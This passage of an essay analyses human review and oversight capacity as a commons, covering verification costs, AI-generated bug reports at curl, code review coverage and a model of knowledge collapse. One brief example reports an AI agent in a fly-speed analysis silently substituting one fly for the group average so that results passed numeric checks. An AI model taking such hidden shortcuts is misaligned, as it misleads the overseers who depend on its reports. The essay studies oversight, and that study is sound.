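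The two problems therefore need different remedies. For crowded national parks, Hardin suggested selling them off or limiting entry by auction, merit, lottery or queue. These measures ration something scarce, but they wouldn't train a claims officer. Rationing appeals or lawsuits to conserve steering capacity would mostly weaken it. Maintaining that capacity requires someone to pay for training and make sure that people practise.

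A limit on automation, such as a law that software may decide no more than 90 per cent of claims, can look like a grazing quota, but it would protect skill only through the practice that staff get from the other 10 per cent. An office that approved those files without reading them would obey the law and still lose the skill. An inspector can enforce a grazing quota by counting cows, but to enforce this limit's purpose she would have to test whether staff can still find mistakes. A herder who obeys a quota also gives up profit but pays nothing, whereas a town that keeps an officer has to pay her salary every year.

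### In defence of the word "commons"

"Commons" may still be the right word. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, use it for any resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, where individual self-interest works against the group. They acknowledge that most knowledge is "relatively nonsubtractive", or non-rival, and does more good when more people share it. On their account, fisheries, libraries and scientific knowledge are alike in that groups use and manage them jointly.

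This definition covers steering capacity without implying that use wears it out. It also draws attention to the people who share a resource and the rules they make, which public goods theory can leave out when it treats everyone as a separate contributor. Wikipedia and open-source software projects have such rules for knowledge, and Frischmann and colleagues describe rare-disease research groups that must agree on how to divide funding, credit authors and protect patients' privacy. These groups manage both rival resources, such as funding, and nonrival ones, such as findings.

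The typical threats to knowledge that Hess and Ostrom list also go beyond overuse. One is enclosure, in which someone restricts access to a shared resource. If the company that supplied the benefits software kept the case files and decision rules secret, outsiders could not learn to check its work, even if many were willing to try. Hess and Ostrom also list degradation and failure to sustain the resource. A town that no longer trains anyone is an example of failure to sustain it.

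Knowledge is an imperfect model for steering capacity, though. Levine, another contributor to the book, explains that Hess and Ostrom divide knowledge into ideas, artifacts such as articles and databases, and facilities such as libraries and laboratories. An idea can sit in a book for a century until someone needs it, but the ability to decide a housing claim from the file can't be stored that way. If a library preserved every regulation and training manual after the last officer had retired, the town would still have nobody who could use them quickly and well.

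Frischmann and colleagues use "commons" more strictly, to mean a way of governing a resource in which members of a community share it on terms the community has set. By that standard, the hundred towns do not have a commons, because their shared benefit appeared as a by-product, with no members, no terms and nobody responsible for it. Calling it a commons would then be a proposal that the towns start to govern it together. That may well be a good proposal, but it does not depend on the claim that delegation uses up skill as grazing uses up a pasture.

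### Human attention

Attention resembles a pasture much more than the other parts of steering capacity do. Suppose a review office has 100 hours a week for appeals and each appeal takes an hour. An additional appeal delays no one when the office receives 80 a week, but it makes someone else wait when the office receives 120. The person who files it gets all of its possible benefit and bears only a small part of the delay, as in Hardin's arithmetic. If anyone may file and filing takes almost no money or effort, the office has the open access that Hardin described.

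An office could adapt his list of ways to ration a park by charging a fee, putting the strongest cases first, drawing lots or making everyone queue. Each method would be unfair to somebody. A fee would deter poor claimants with good cases, and a queue would hurt people who need the money now.

An overloaded office gets another 100 hours of reviewers' time next week, however many appeals it received this week, so it resembles a crowded bridge more than an overgrazed pasture. But Ostrom points out that traffic heavier than a bridge was built for can destroy it. Reviewers who face an endless queue may resign, and while they stay, they cannot train anyone during the hours they spend on the queue. Overusing attention can therefore reduce understanding too, by cutting off the supply of new reviewers.

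## Is human review time being overused?

If an office has 1,000 hours for review and each item takes an hour, it can check half of 2,000 items but only 5 per cent of 20,000. Suppose 2 per cent of the items contain a serious mistake. Reviewers who pick items at random will find about 20 of the 40 mistakes in 2,000 items. With 20,000 items, they will still find about 20 mistakes, but will miss about 380. They could look at all 20,000 items only by spending three minutes on each.

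AI makes the second situation more common because it reduces the effort of producing things that people then have to check. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, wrote in February 2026 that contributions had become easier to create but not to review (reported in Chiang, 2026, *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*).

Review time is rival, but whether it is non-excludable depends on who can send the reviewer work. A company's managers decide whose work its reviewers check. Courts, benefits appeal offices and volunteer projects that accept reports from anyone have much less control over who uses their reviewers' time, so that time is a common-pool resource.

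A full queue can result from either overuse or under-provision. In Hardin's sense, people overuse reviewers only when they submit items whose review is worth less than the reviews it displaces. If every item in the queue is worth the time it takes to review, the problem is under-provision, because nobody has paid for enough reviewers.

### What a useful hour of review requires

Dividing hours by items assumes that reviewers spend all of that time checking the items rather than just looking at them. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, explains why this assumption often fails for AI agents. It says a reviewer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see clearly what steps it took, control what it may do, and be able to intervene in time. Developers often concentrate on intervention by adding a pause button or an approval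 prompt, but a pause button is little use to a reviewer who can't tell when to press it.

In one example, a biology laboratory testing AI agents had an agent compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the results fell within the permitted margin, and anyone who checked only the numbers would have accepted them. The researchers discovered the shortcut when they reviewed the agent's steps.

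Reviewing the steps takes time. In another case that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the simple question of which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The log was 7,230 words long, so a reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour just to read it.

A good display can help a reviewer check more in an hour. One researcher at the laboratory plots the movements of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate, so he can see at a glance whether an analysis has gone wrong early on. But the plot would look normal even if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame. Passi and Singh therefore want employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop a system, because a reviewer without them mostly serves to take the blame.

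### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the ability to verify work becomes the scarce input as AI makes the work itself cheap. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.) They compare two costs for each kind of task:

cost to automate = i / K

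cost to verify = w × t / S

Here i is how hard the task is to automate, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the available computing power and reusable knowledge. An expert's wage is w, her experience is S, and t is how long a mistake takes to become apparent, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a bad investment. The whole wait counts as a cost because whoever approved the work is responsible for it until the result is known.

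A firm automates a task if that costs less than the wage, and it checks the result only if checking costs less than it is willing to pay. More computing power lowers the cost of automating but not the cost of checking. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check fall into what Catalini and his co-authors call the "runaway risk zone".

Suppose that 40 of 100 kinds of task are cheap enough to automate, and that firms can afford to check 60 per cent of tasks, whether or not they are cheap to automate. Firms then automate 40 kinds, checking 24 and leaving 16 unchecked. If the number cheap enough to automate doubles to 80, they check 48 and leave 32 unchecked. The paper also predicts that experience will shrink as AI takes over the junior work that trains experts. If that cuts the share firms can afford to check to 45 per cent, they check 36 of the 80 and leave 44 unchecked.

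But the unchecked zone need not keep growing. Tools that revealed mistakes in half the time would halve the cost of every check, and Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them. Their forecast of a widening gap depends on the cost of automation falling faster than the cost of verification, which is consistent with their equations but doesn't follow from them. Hiring more experienced experts may not lower the cost of verification. An expert with twice the experience needs half the time, but if her wage is three times as high, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect the best verifiers to go to industries such as medicine and finance, where failure is expensive for the firm itself.

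The model describes scarcity, which is not quite the same as overuse. Firms pay for an expert's time, so it is not open to everyone, and her wage can rise when many firms want her. In Catalini and colleagues' account, the market failure is that each firm checks too little, as each of the hundred towns employed too few claims officers. A firm that verifies its AI systems also creates precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other firms use for free, while a firm that doesn't verify leaves much of the possible harm to others. Hardin's argument applies only if the people who send in the work get the reviewer's time for free.

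### One company's reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other programmers normally review before it is merged into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

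The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
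| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers were doing as much as before, but coverage fell because output grew faster than review. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.67), slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

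It is harder to show that this did any damage. The merge rate changed little, but that could mean approval had become easier to get. Reverts, in which programmers undo an earlier change, are more informative, and their share of pull requests fell slightly. Bug fixes followed AI-written changes a little more often than other changes, but so did new features, which suggests the programmers making the AI-written changes were just busier. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Their measures would miss serious incidents and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, but the company may also have been reviewing more than it needed to before.

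Changes that did get a thorough review took longer than before the surge, when the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first draft to decision. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company shortened its overall delays mainly by letting more changes skip thorough review. AI-written changes spent about 20 per cent longer in human review than comparable ones, though they needed no more rounds of revision. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code.

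The company's engineers had something like a herder's incentive, since each got credit for submitting changes that colleagues had to review. But the company employed both the engineers and their reviewers. It could hire more reviewers, change the target or decide which changes needed no human review, and it would suffer much of the harm if it chose badly. Its review time was a private resource, although mistakes that reviewers missed might also harm its customers.

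The evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the projects of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. If AI-written code had been crowding out review of other work, that share should have fallen. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among heavy users of AI agents ("fleet operators" in the paper), the rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. Reviewers seem to have let some of the extra work through without formal review while checking other code about as often as before.

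In open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and change, outsiders can also escape scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5 per cent of the pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who did not own the code in question. Projects closed most of these requests without an explicit review, and contributors with little ownership got approval faster than core members.

### Reviewers open to everyone

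The best-documented flood of reports hit curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. From April 2019 the project paid "bug bounties" to people who reported security flaws. By Chiang's account, it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. In the early years over 15 per cent of reports described a real vulnerability, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent did. Some AI-generated reports described functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened.

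In January 2026 the curl project received seven bug bounty submissions within sixteen hours. None of the 20 it had received since New Year described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of the month. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find and make up problems.

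This resembled the overgrazing of Hardin's pasture, except that the projects offered rewards that encouraged people to use up reviewers' time. Suppose a project offers 1,000 for a real vulnerability and a careless report has a 2 per cent chance of describing one. The report is worth 20 on average to its sender, which is too little for a day's work but enough for a minute with an AI system. A volunteer may then spend hours showing that the report is wrong.

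Within months the junk reports had gone, and the project was busier than before. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in the spring that really good reports, almost all written with the help of AI, were arriving at a "never-before seen" frequency. Maintainers of several other projects agreed, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Stenberg mainly credited better AI tools. The project had received a report about every 50 hours in 2025 and now received one nearly every day, according to ETN's *Avoimen koodin kehittäjillä uusi ongelma*. Of the new reports, about 15 or 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, and another third described other real bugs. At those rates, reports had doubled, while real vulnerabilities had risen from at most nine a year to about 57.

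Each vulnerability report takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. At six hours each, one report a day would take 42 hours a week. Some people advised the project to ignore anything AI had helped to write. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied that this would leave users exposed to real flaws.

These reports make curl safer for everyone who relies on it, and most are probably worth the hours they take to review. The project has too few reviewers, but "overuse" is the wrong word for most of these reports. Stenberg's remedy, as ETN reports it, is to find paying users so that the project can hire more people. Free-riding makes such users hard to find.

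Duplicate reports are a clearer case of overuse. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes him advising people who report flaws to write a fix too. The tenth report of a flaw adds almost nothing, but someone has to read it to find out that it is a duplicate. Senders often can't know that a flaw has already been reported, because projects usually keep security reports secret until they have a fix. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, told colleagues that maintainers were giving up this secrecy for flaws that anyone with the same tools could find the next day.

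Overload may also drive reviewers away. Stenberg wrote that handling the false reports took "a serious mental toll", in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that low-quality AI submissions affect large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. The survey measures concern, which is weaker evidence than a count of people who quit.

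### Fees, filters and AI triage

Reviewers can do a good deal to protect their time. By February 2026, GitHub let projects accept pull requests only from approved collaborators. In June it let them limit how many pull requests a newcomer could have open at once, and in October it added automatic exemptions for established accounts and people whose earlier work a project had merged. Chiang reports that a website tracking policies on AI contributions listed 221 projects by 20 November. Of these, 24 banned AI-generated work, and most of the others accepted it on conditions such as disclosure or human checking. Review time in open-source software is therefore more excludable than it was a year earlier.

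A deposit can deter careless reports without turning everyone away. Suppose the project that offers 1,000 also asks for a deposit of 50, which it returns only if the vulnerability is real. A sender whose report has a 2 per cent chance of being real now loses 29 on average, because the expected reward is 20 and the expected loss of deposit is 49. A sender with a 15 per cent chance, roughly curl's recent rate, still gains about 108. A deposit would have helped curl in January 2026 but would do little about a large number of good reports.

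Automated tests can also save reviewers time. Security reports overloaded curl, but pull requests caused no trouble because nobody has to look at one until it has passed about 200 automated checks. Security reports have no equivalent tests. GitHub's bounty programme now requires a working demonstration of the flaw, so the sender does some of the checking.

AI triage, in which an AI system selects what people review first, could help reviewers find more mistakes in the same amount of time. In the office with 20,000 items, suppose such a tool picks out 1,000 that contain half of the 400 mistakes. The reviewers would find 200 mistakes instead of 20, but they would still miss 200, ten times as many as when there were only 2,000 items.

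The office could have a second AI system check everything. If it overlooked one mistake in ten, 40 would get through. If it shared the first system's blind spots and overlooked eight in ten, 320 would. In both cases, the office could report that everything had been checked. Catalini and colleagues warn about this kind of false confidence. AI review also creates work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 per cent of developers reported checking whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. The study did not find that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more code, although this may be partly because teams with the most work are most likely to adopt it.

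Exclusion also does harm. Chiang worries most about a GitHub setting that stops outsiders from opening "issues", the main way for people who don't write code to report a problem. Shubham Shah, a respected security researcher, told Help Net Security that he might stop sending original work to programmes that can't tell him from someone with no record. A software project can still do its job despite losses like these, but a benefits appeal office has much less freedom to exclude people. Its job is to hear from strangers, so it can't require the woman who lost a third of her housing support to have won an appeal before.

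## How can accurate AI advice run down shared knowledge?

Accurate AI advice can run down shared knowledge because people who get good answers have less reason to learn, and other people may depend on the knowledge they would have gained. In the example of the hundred towns, each town that replaced its claims officer with software shrank the pool of skilled people that every town relied on. In the theoretical working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a similar loss over many generations and find that it can lead to further loss.

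They divide knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works or what kinds of investment exist. Personal knowledge (they call it "context-specific") concerns one person's situation, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's tolerance for risk. A good decision needs both, and people often learn both at once. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and learns something that would help other programmers. She is paid for the repair, while most of the benefit of the general lesson goes to others. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she loses her main reason to investigate, and nobody learns the lesson.

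### The model step by step

In each period a new generation replaces the last and makes its own decisions. Each person estimates one thing about the world and one about her own situation, and an estimate succeeds if it is off by no more than 1. Acemoglu and his co-authors measure knowledge by the precision of these estimates, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. P(X) is the chance that an estimate with precision X succeeds. It is 68 per cent at a precision of 1, 95 per cent at 4, and zero at 0.

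| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X(t) | The stock of general knowledge in period t, as a precision |
| Y(t) | The precision of a person's knowledge of her own situation |
| e(t) | The effort each person puts into learning |
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always above 1) |
| τ | The accuracy of the AI system's personal advice, as a precision |
| λ_I, λ_G | The personal and general knowledge that a unit of effort produces |
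| I | The number of people who pool what they learn |
| σ² | How much people's situations vary |
| Σ² | How much the world changes from one period to the next |
| Δ_G | The value of getting only the general estimate right |
| Δ_X | The extra value of getting both right (Δ_G + Δ_X = 1) |

A person's expected payoff, compared with getting both estimates wrong, is:

U = Δ_G·P(X) + Δ_X·P(X)·P(Y) − e^α/α

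The last term is the cost of her effort. Her personal knowledge comes from what she could have guessed anyway, what she learns and what the AI system tells her:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ

She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

Δ_X·P(X)·λ_I·P′(Y) = e^(α−1)

The left side is the gain, and P′(Y) is how fast her chance of success rises as Y increases. This rate falls quickly, from 0.242 when Y is 1 to 0.027 when Y is 4, so an AI system that raises Y from 1 to 4 removes almost nine-tenths of the gain from further effort. General knowledge has the opposite effect. A higher P(X) makes effort more worthwhile, because someone who understands the disease can do more with a careful reading of her own symptoms.

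Nothing on the left side rewards her for adding to general knowledge. Her contribution is tiny, and it only reaches later generations. But everyone's contributions together determine how much those generations know:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·I·e(t)) + Σ²

Learning adds precision to the stock, X. Then the world changes, as when a new disease appears or a government rewrites its housing rules, and this adds uncertainty, Σ², so X can never exceed 1/Σ². If Σ² is 1 and everyone stops learning when X is 1, the stock falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. It loses a smaller share each time, unlike the stock of claims officers, which lost the same share every year.

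### Recovery or collapse

Suppose there is no AI advice, the other constants equal one, and general knowledge has almost disappeared, with X at 0.01. To keep X there, people must supply X²/(1 − X) of effort, which is about X², or 0.0001.

The effort people choose depends on α. The gain from a little more effort is P(0.01) × P′(1), or about 0.080 × 0.242 = 0.019, and people choose the effort e at which e^(α−1) equals this gain. If α is 1.5, they choose about 0.00037, nearly four times what is needed, and the stock grows to about 0.0103 by the next period. If α is 1.2, they choose less than three billionths, and the stock shrinks.

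Whether general knowledge recovers from a very low level depends on how fast effort falls as X falls. When X is small, P(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people choose is roughly proportional to X^(1/(2(α−1))), while the effort needed to maintain X is proportional to X². Halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter. If α is 1.5, it cuts the effort people choose only to a half, so a very small stock always recovers. If α is 1.2, it cuts their effort to less than a fifth, so the shortfall grows relative to the effort needed and general knowledge drifts towards zero.

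The dividing line is α = 1.25, where the effort people choose is also proportional to X². The elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage by which effort changes when its marginal return changes by 1 per cent, equals 1/(α − 1), so the dividing line is an elasticity of 4. At that elasticity, people cut their effort to a sixteenth when its marginal return halves.

When the elasticity is below 4, the trap doesn't occur, because knowledge settles at the same positive level from any positive starting amount. More accurate AI advice gradually lowers that level, and both knowledge and welfare approach zero as accuracy increases without limit.

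When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI advice is not too accurate, shared knowledge has two stable levels, a healthy one and zero. It settles at the healthy level if it starts above a tipping point between the two, and falls to zero if it starts below. More accurate advice lowers the healthy level and raises the tipping point until they meet. If advice is more accurate than that, knowledge ends up at zero wherever it starts.

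### Better advice, worse decisions

A numerical example shows why people might welcome such advice at first. Suppose α is 1.2, a million people pool what they learn, and the other constants are one. Setting Δ_X to one means that a decision succeeds only if both estimates do. The cost of effort is then negligible, so welfare is the share of decisions that succeed.

| Accuracy of AI advice | Healthy level of general knowledge | Tipping point | Successful decisions in the long run |
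|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.99 | 0.00001 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.003 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 42% |
| Above about 1.05 | None | None | 0% |

The long-run figures assume that society starts above the tipping point. Success peaks at an accuracy of about 0.6. Up to that point, people gain more from better personal advice than they lose from the decline in general knowledge. Beyond it, each further improvement in advice helps less, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak under a mild condition on how much people can guess about their own situation. The peak may be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice makes people worse off in the long run.

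When advice with an accuracy of 1 first arrives, the share of decisions that succeed rises from 46 to 57 per cent, so the first generation is right to use it. Later generations inherit less general knowledge, and the success rate falls to 42 per cent. By then, anyone who gave up the AI system would succeed only 34 per cent of the time, because they would lose the advice without regaining the general knowledge. People can make the best available choice at every stage and still end up worse off than if the system had never existed.

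The figures depend on the constants, so they don't predict how accurate real AI systems can safely become. They do show that a trial comparing people with and without AI would miss the damage to general knowledge, because both groups draw on the same stock of it. In this example, AI users would do better in every trial until that stock was gone.

### Less precise advice or better pooling

In one of the two remedies Acemoglu and colleagues derive, a regulator could make AI advice less precise by adding random noise, which they call "garbling". If the advice has accuracy τ and the noise has precision κ, people receive advice with accuracy 1/(1/τ + 1/κ). Noise with a precision of 0.75 would reduce an accuracy of 3 to 0.6, the best level in the example.

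If knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, capping the accuracy of AI advice at the best level comes too late. The regulator must first suppress AI advice entirely until people have rebuilt that knowledge. In the example, about twelve periods of advice with an accuracy of 2 would reduce general knowledge to 0.08. Lowering the accuracy to 1 would not save it, because the tipping point at that accuracy is 0.09, but lowering it to 0.6 or imposing a short moratorium would. If knowledge had fallen below 0.003, only a moratorium, or at least a much stricter cap, would work.

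This policy would do more harm in practice than it does in the model. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so a moratorium of any length does not lower their measure, provided it eventually ends. Real patients would get worse advice during the moratorium. Recovery is also quick in the model, because each new generation can learn as easily as the last. In the example, two periods without AI raise the stock from 0.08 to above 0.9. A real office would recover more slowly if few experienced staff were left to teach.

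*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), a critical appraisal of the model, calls the accuracy cap politically infeasible. No developer wants to make its product worse than a competitor's, and states that lead in AI have little reason to agree to a worldwide limit. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so it is hard to define in law. Kallel and El Louadi think sector-specific rules are more realistic, since several professions already restrict how their members may give advice.

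The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better, through public forums, professional networks or open repositories. This raises I, which always helps in the model. If ten million people pooled what they learned instead of one million, the healthy level at an AI accuracy of 1 would rise from 0.45 to 0.94, and 56 per cent of decisions would succeed instead of 42. But pooling gives only limited protection, because collapse is still the only outcome above a certain AI accuracy. The tenfold increase raises that limit from about 1.05 to 1.7, and another tenfold increase raises it to 2.4. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the limit grows only with the logarithm of I, so AI accuracy could overtake it.

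Who pools the knowledge also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of conditions. Systems that pool knowledge locally or by topic do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. A member-run public forum and a chatbot trained on that forum both pool knowledge, but the result that more pooling always helps comes from a model in which AI does not distort what people share.

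### Which assumptions matter most?

Kallel and El Louadi consider the elasticity of effort the most important unknown, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate it. An elasticity above 4 seems unlikely for doctors or lawyers, whose licences require years of training and who are liable for their mistakes. It seems more plausible for a programmer with a single bug to fix, who may stop investigating altogether. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, calls learning in professions with mandatory training "sticky" and predicts that AI will erode collective knowledge there without eliminating it.

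The figure of 4 also depends on two assumptions. The first is that halving people's effort halves what they add to general knowledge. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let the contribution grow with effort as e^β, and the dividing line becomes 4/β. If β is 2, so that shallow learning contributes very little, the trap can arise at any elasticity above 2. The second assumption is that knowledge becomes outdated only because the world changes. If people also lost a fixed share of it each period, as in Gan and Gan's model of checking skill, the effort needed to maintain a small stock X would be proportional to X rather than X², and with β at 1 the dividing line would again be 2. The trap may therefore arise more easily when the knowledge consists of skills that people forget.

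Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the elasticity by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and tracking what their members contribute to shared repositories and documentation. Such a study should separate people who contribute less from people who stop contributing. It would mostly measure short-run responses, while collapse depends on how people behave after norms and institutions have adapted. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fits the model, but it could also mean that people now do the same reasoning somewhere less visible.

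The assumption that personal knowledge is worthless without general knowledge helps to create the trap. If it holds, effort brings no reward when X is zero, so people in a society with no general knowledge have no reason to start learning. If personal knowledge had even a little value by itself, people would still make some effort at X = 0, and that effort would begin to rebuild the general stock. Personal knowledge often does have some value by itself. A tenant who knows her rent and income may notice that a payment looks wrong without understanding the housing rules. A patient can benefit from a correct prescription without knowing any pharmacology, if the AI system's recommendation already takes the pharmacology into account.

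In the base case, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins, has already added a great deal. AI could also help people pool more of what they learn, for example by turning a one-off repair into documentation that others can use. Acemoglu and colleagues consider both possibilities in extensions of their model. If AI improves pooling as it becomes more accurate, general knowledge still disappears in the long run unless pooling improves very fast. With α at 1.2, pooling would have to grow about twelvefold with each additional unit of accuracy to prevent this.

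If AI generates general knowledge by itself, as it can in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, the stock of general knowledge can no longer settle at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that more accurate personal advice still reduces effort and general knowledge, but not that it still makes people worse off. In the numerical example, it may not. Suppose AI adds a precision of 0.1 to the general stock each period. Even if nobody makes any effort, the stock stays at 0.27, and with perfect personal advice 40 per cent of decisions succeed, fewer than without AI. If AI adds 1, the stock stays at 0.62 and 57 per cent succeed, above the earlier peak of 52. People added about 120 per period before AI, so replacing less than a hundredth of their contribution is enough to pass that peak. This is because the stock cannot exceed 1 in a changing world, and most of what people added made little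 difference.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that people can provide a steady supply of this kind too. In the model, generations do not overlap, everyone is alike, and general knowledge is only a by-product. Robbins cites anthropological research on grandmothers, who spend their later years helping younger relatives survive and passing on what they know. Experienced doctors, engineers and teachers may play a similar part. They produce and correct general knowledge as their main work, so better personal advice from AI does not remove their reason to do it. Adding even a few of them to the model keeps knowledge from falling to zero.

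This objection is strong against complete collapse but weaker against a serious decline, because the level at which the stock of knowledge settles depends on how much such people contribute, as the figures for AI-generated knowledge show. The supply of experienced people may also depend on the effort that AI replaces. Robbins describes them as having decades of accumulated judgment, and today's claims experts acquired theirs by deciding claims. Robbins's proposal to create senior positions for auditing and correcting AI output would help most if the people in them also trained successors.

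Kallel and El Louadi also argue that past fears of cognitive decline, including Socrates' complaint that writing would weaken memory, proved wrong. They add that earlier tools mostly stored and transmitted the results of thinking, while AI agents can replace the reasoning itself. The past errors are therefore some reason to doubt similar fears about AI, but the comparison is loose.

They also expect AI advice itself to deteriorate once the human knowledge behind it has declined. That prediction comes from their simplified version of the model. In the original base case, the advice stays equally accurate forever, and people fail because they lack the general knowledge to go with it. Baumann, Akçay and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model the decline in AI quality that occurs when developers train systems on the output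 of earlier ones. They find that AI can reduce welfare this way too.

Research on Rogers' paradox suggests one way out. The paradox is an anthropological result in which the ability to copy others easily leaves a population no better off, because copiers add no new knowledge about a changing world. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people can copy an AI system. The paradox persists unless people learn for themselves after the copied answer fails, which requires them to notice the failure.

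### From private decisions to oversight

Acemoglu and colleagues model people making decisions for themselves, so their results don't directly apply to voters, courts or auditors. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer extends the argument to democratic government. He thinks markets reward personalised prediction but under-reward public reasoning and checking claims, and he wants universities, public agencies and civic bodies to maintain shared knowledge that outsiders can audit. He does not formally model how losing shared knowledge would affect institutions.

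The extension is an inference, and it applies more to understanding than to attention, leverage or organisation. In the benefits office, general knowledge would include how the housing rules work and where decisions tend to go wrong, while personal knowledge would be the details of one claim. Caseworkers and claimants' advisers learned the rules by working through individual claims, so fewer people will learn them if an AI system decides every claim and explains each decision well enough to satisfy the claimant.

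The model's conclusion carries over only if overseers depend on knowledge that people pick up while handling particular cases, people learn much less when AI handles those cases, and too few others produce the same knowledge for a living. These conditions may hold for housing claims in a small town, but that is less plausible for a central bank, which many economists study as their main job.

Oversight also requires a different measure of harm. In the model, losing general knowledge hurts people because their own decisions get worse. In the benefits office, the harm would come from being unable to catch a later mistake. Its size would depend on how often mistakes happen and how much damage they do before someone notices, and the payoff equation includes none of this.

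People in the model also know exactly how accurate their advice is and how much general knowledge they have. A council that has stopped testing its staff knows neither, so it could keep relying on the software after a better-informed council would have started training people again.

AI-generated general knowledge would also help less with oversight than with private decisions. A patient benefits from a correct account of her disease whoever produced it, but a town checking its benefits software gains little from an account of the housing rules written by the same software, because any error in how the software interprets the rules would appear in both its decisions and its account. The town would need a source whose mistakes were at least partly independent of the software's, such as a caseworker who still decides some claims by reading the case file.

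## What does the evidence show about skills, professions and shared knowledge?

A caseworker who can decide claims without the software usually learned how in a junior job. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that AI gives employers a reason to cut such jobs while they go on relying on people who once held them. Lovett uses "cognitive commons" to mean the pool of deeply skilled people in a profession, on whom every employer in the field depends. Kallel and El Louadi's appraisal of the knowledge-collapse model has almost the same title, but Lovett writes about how professions renew themselves.

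Employers used to maintain this pool without meaning to, because they hired juniors to do junior work and the juniors became experts by doing it. Lovett calls this "accidental alignment", another case of by-product provision. Once an AI system does the junior work, an employer can save the juniors' salaries and plan to hire experienced people when it needs them. Those people are available because other employers trained them five to twenty years ago.

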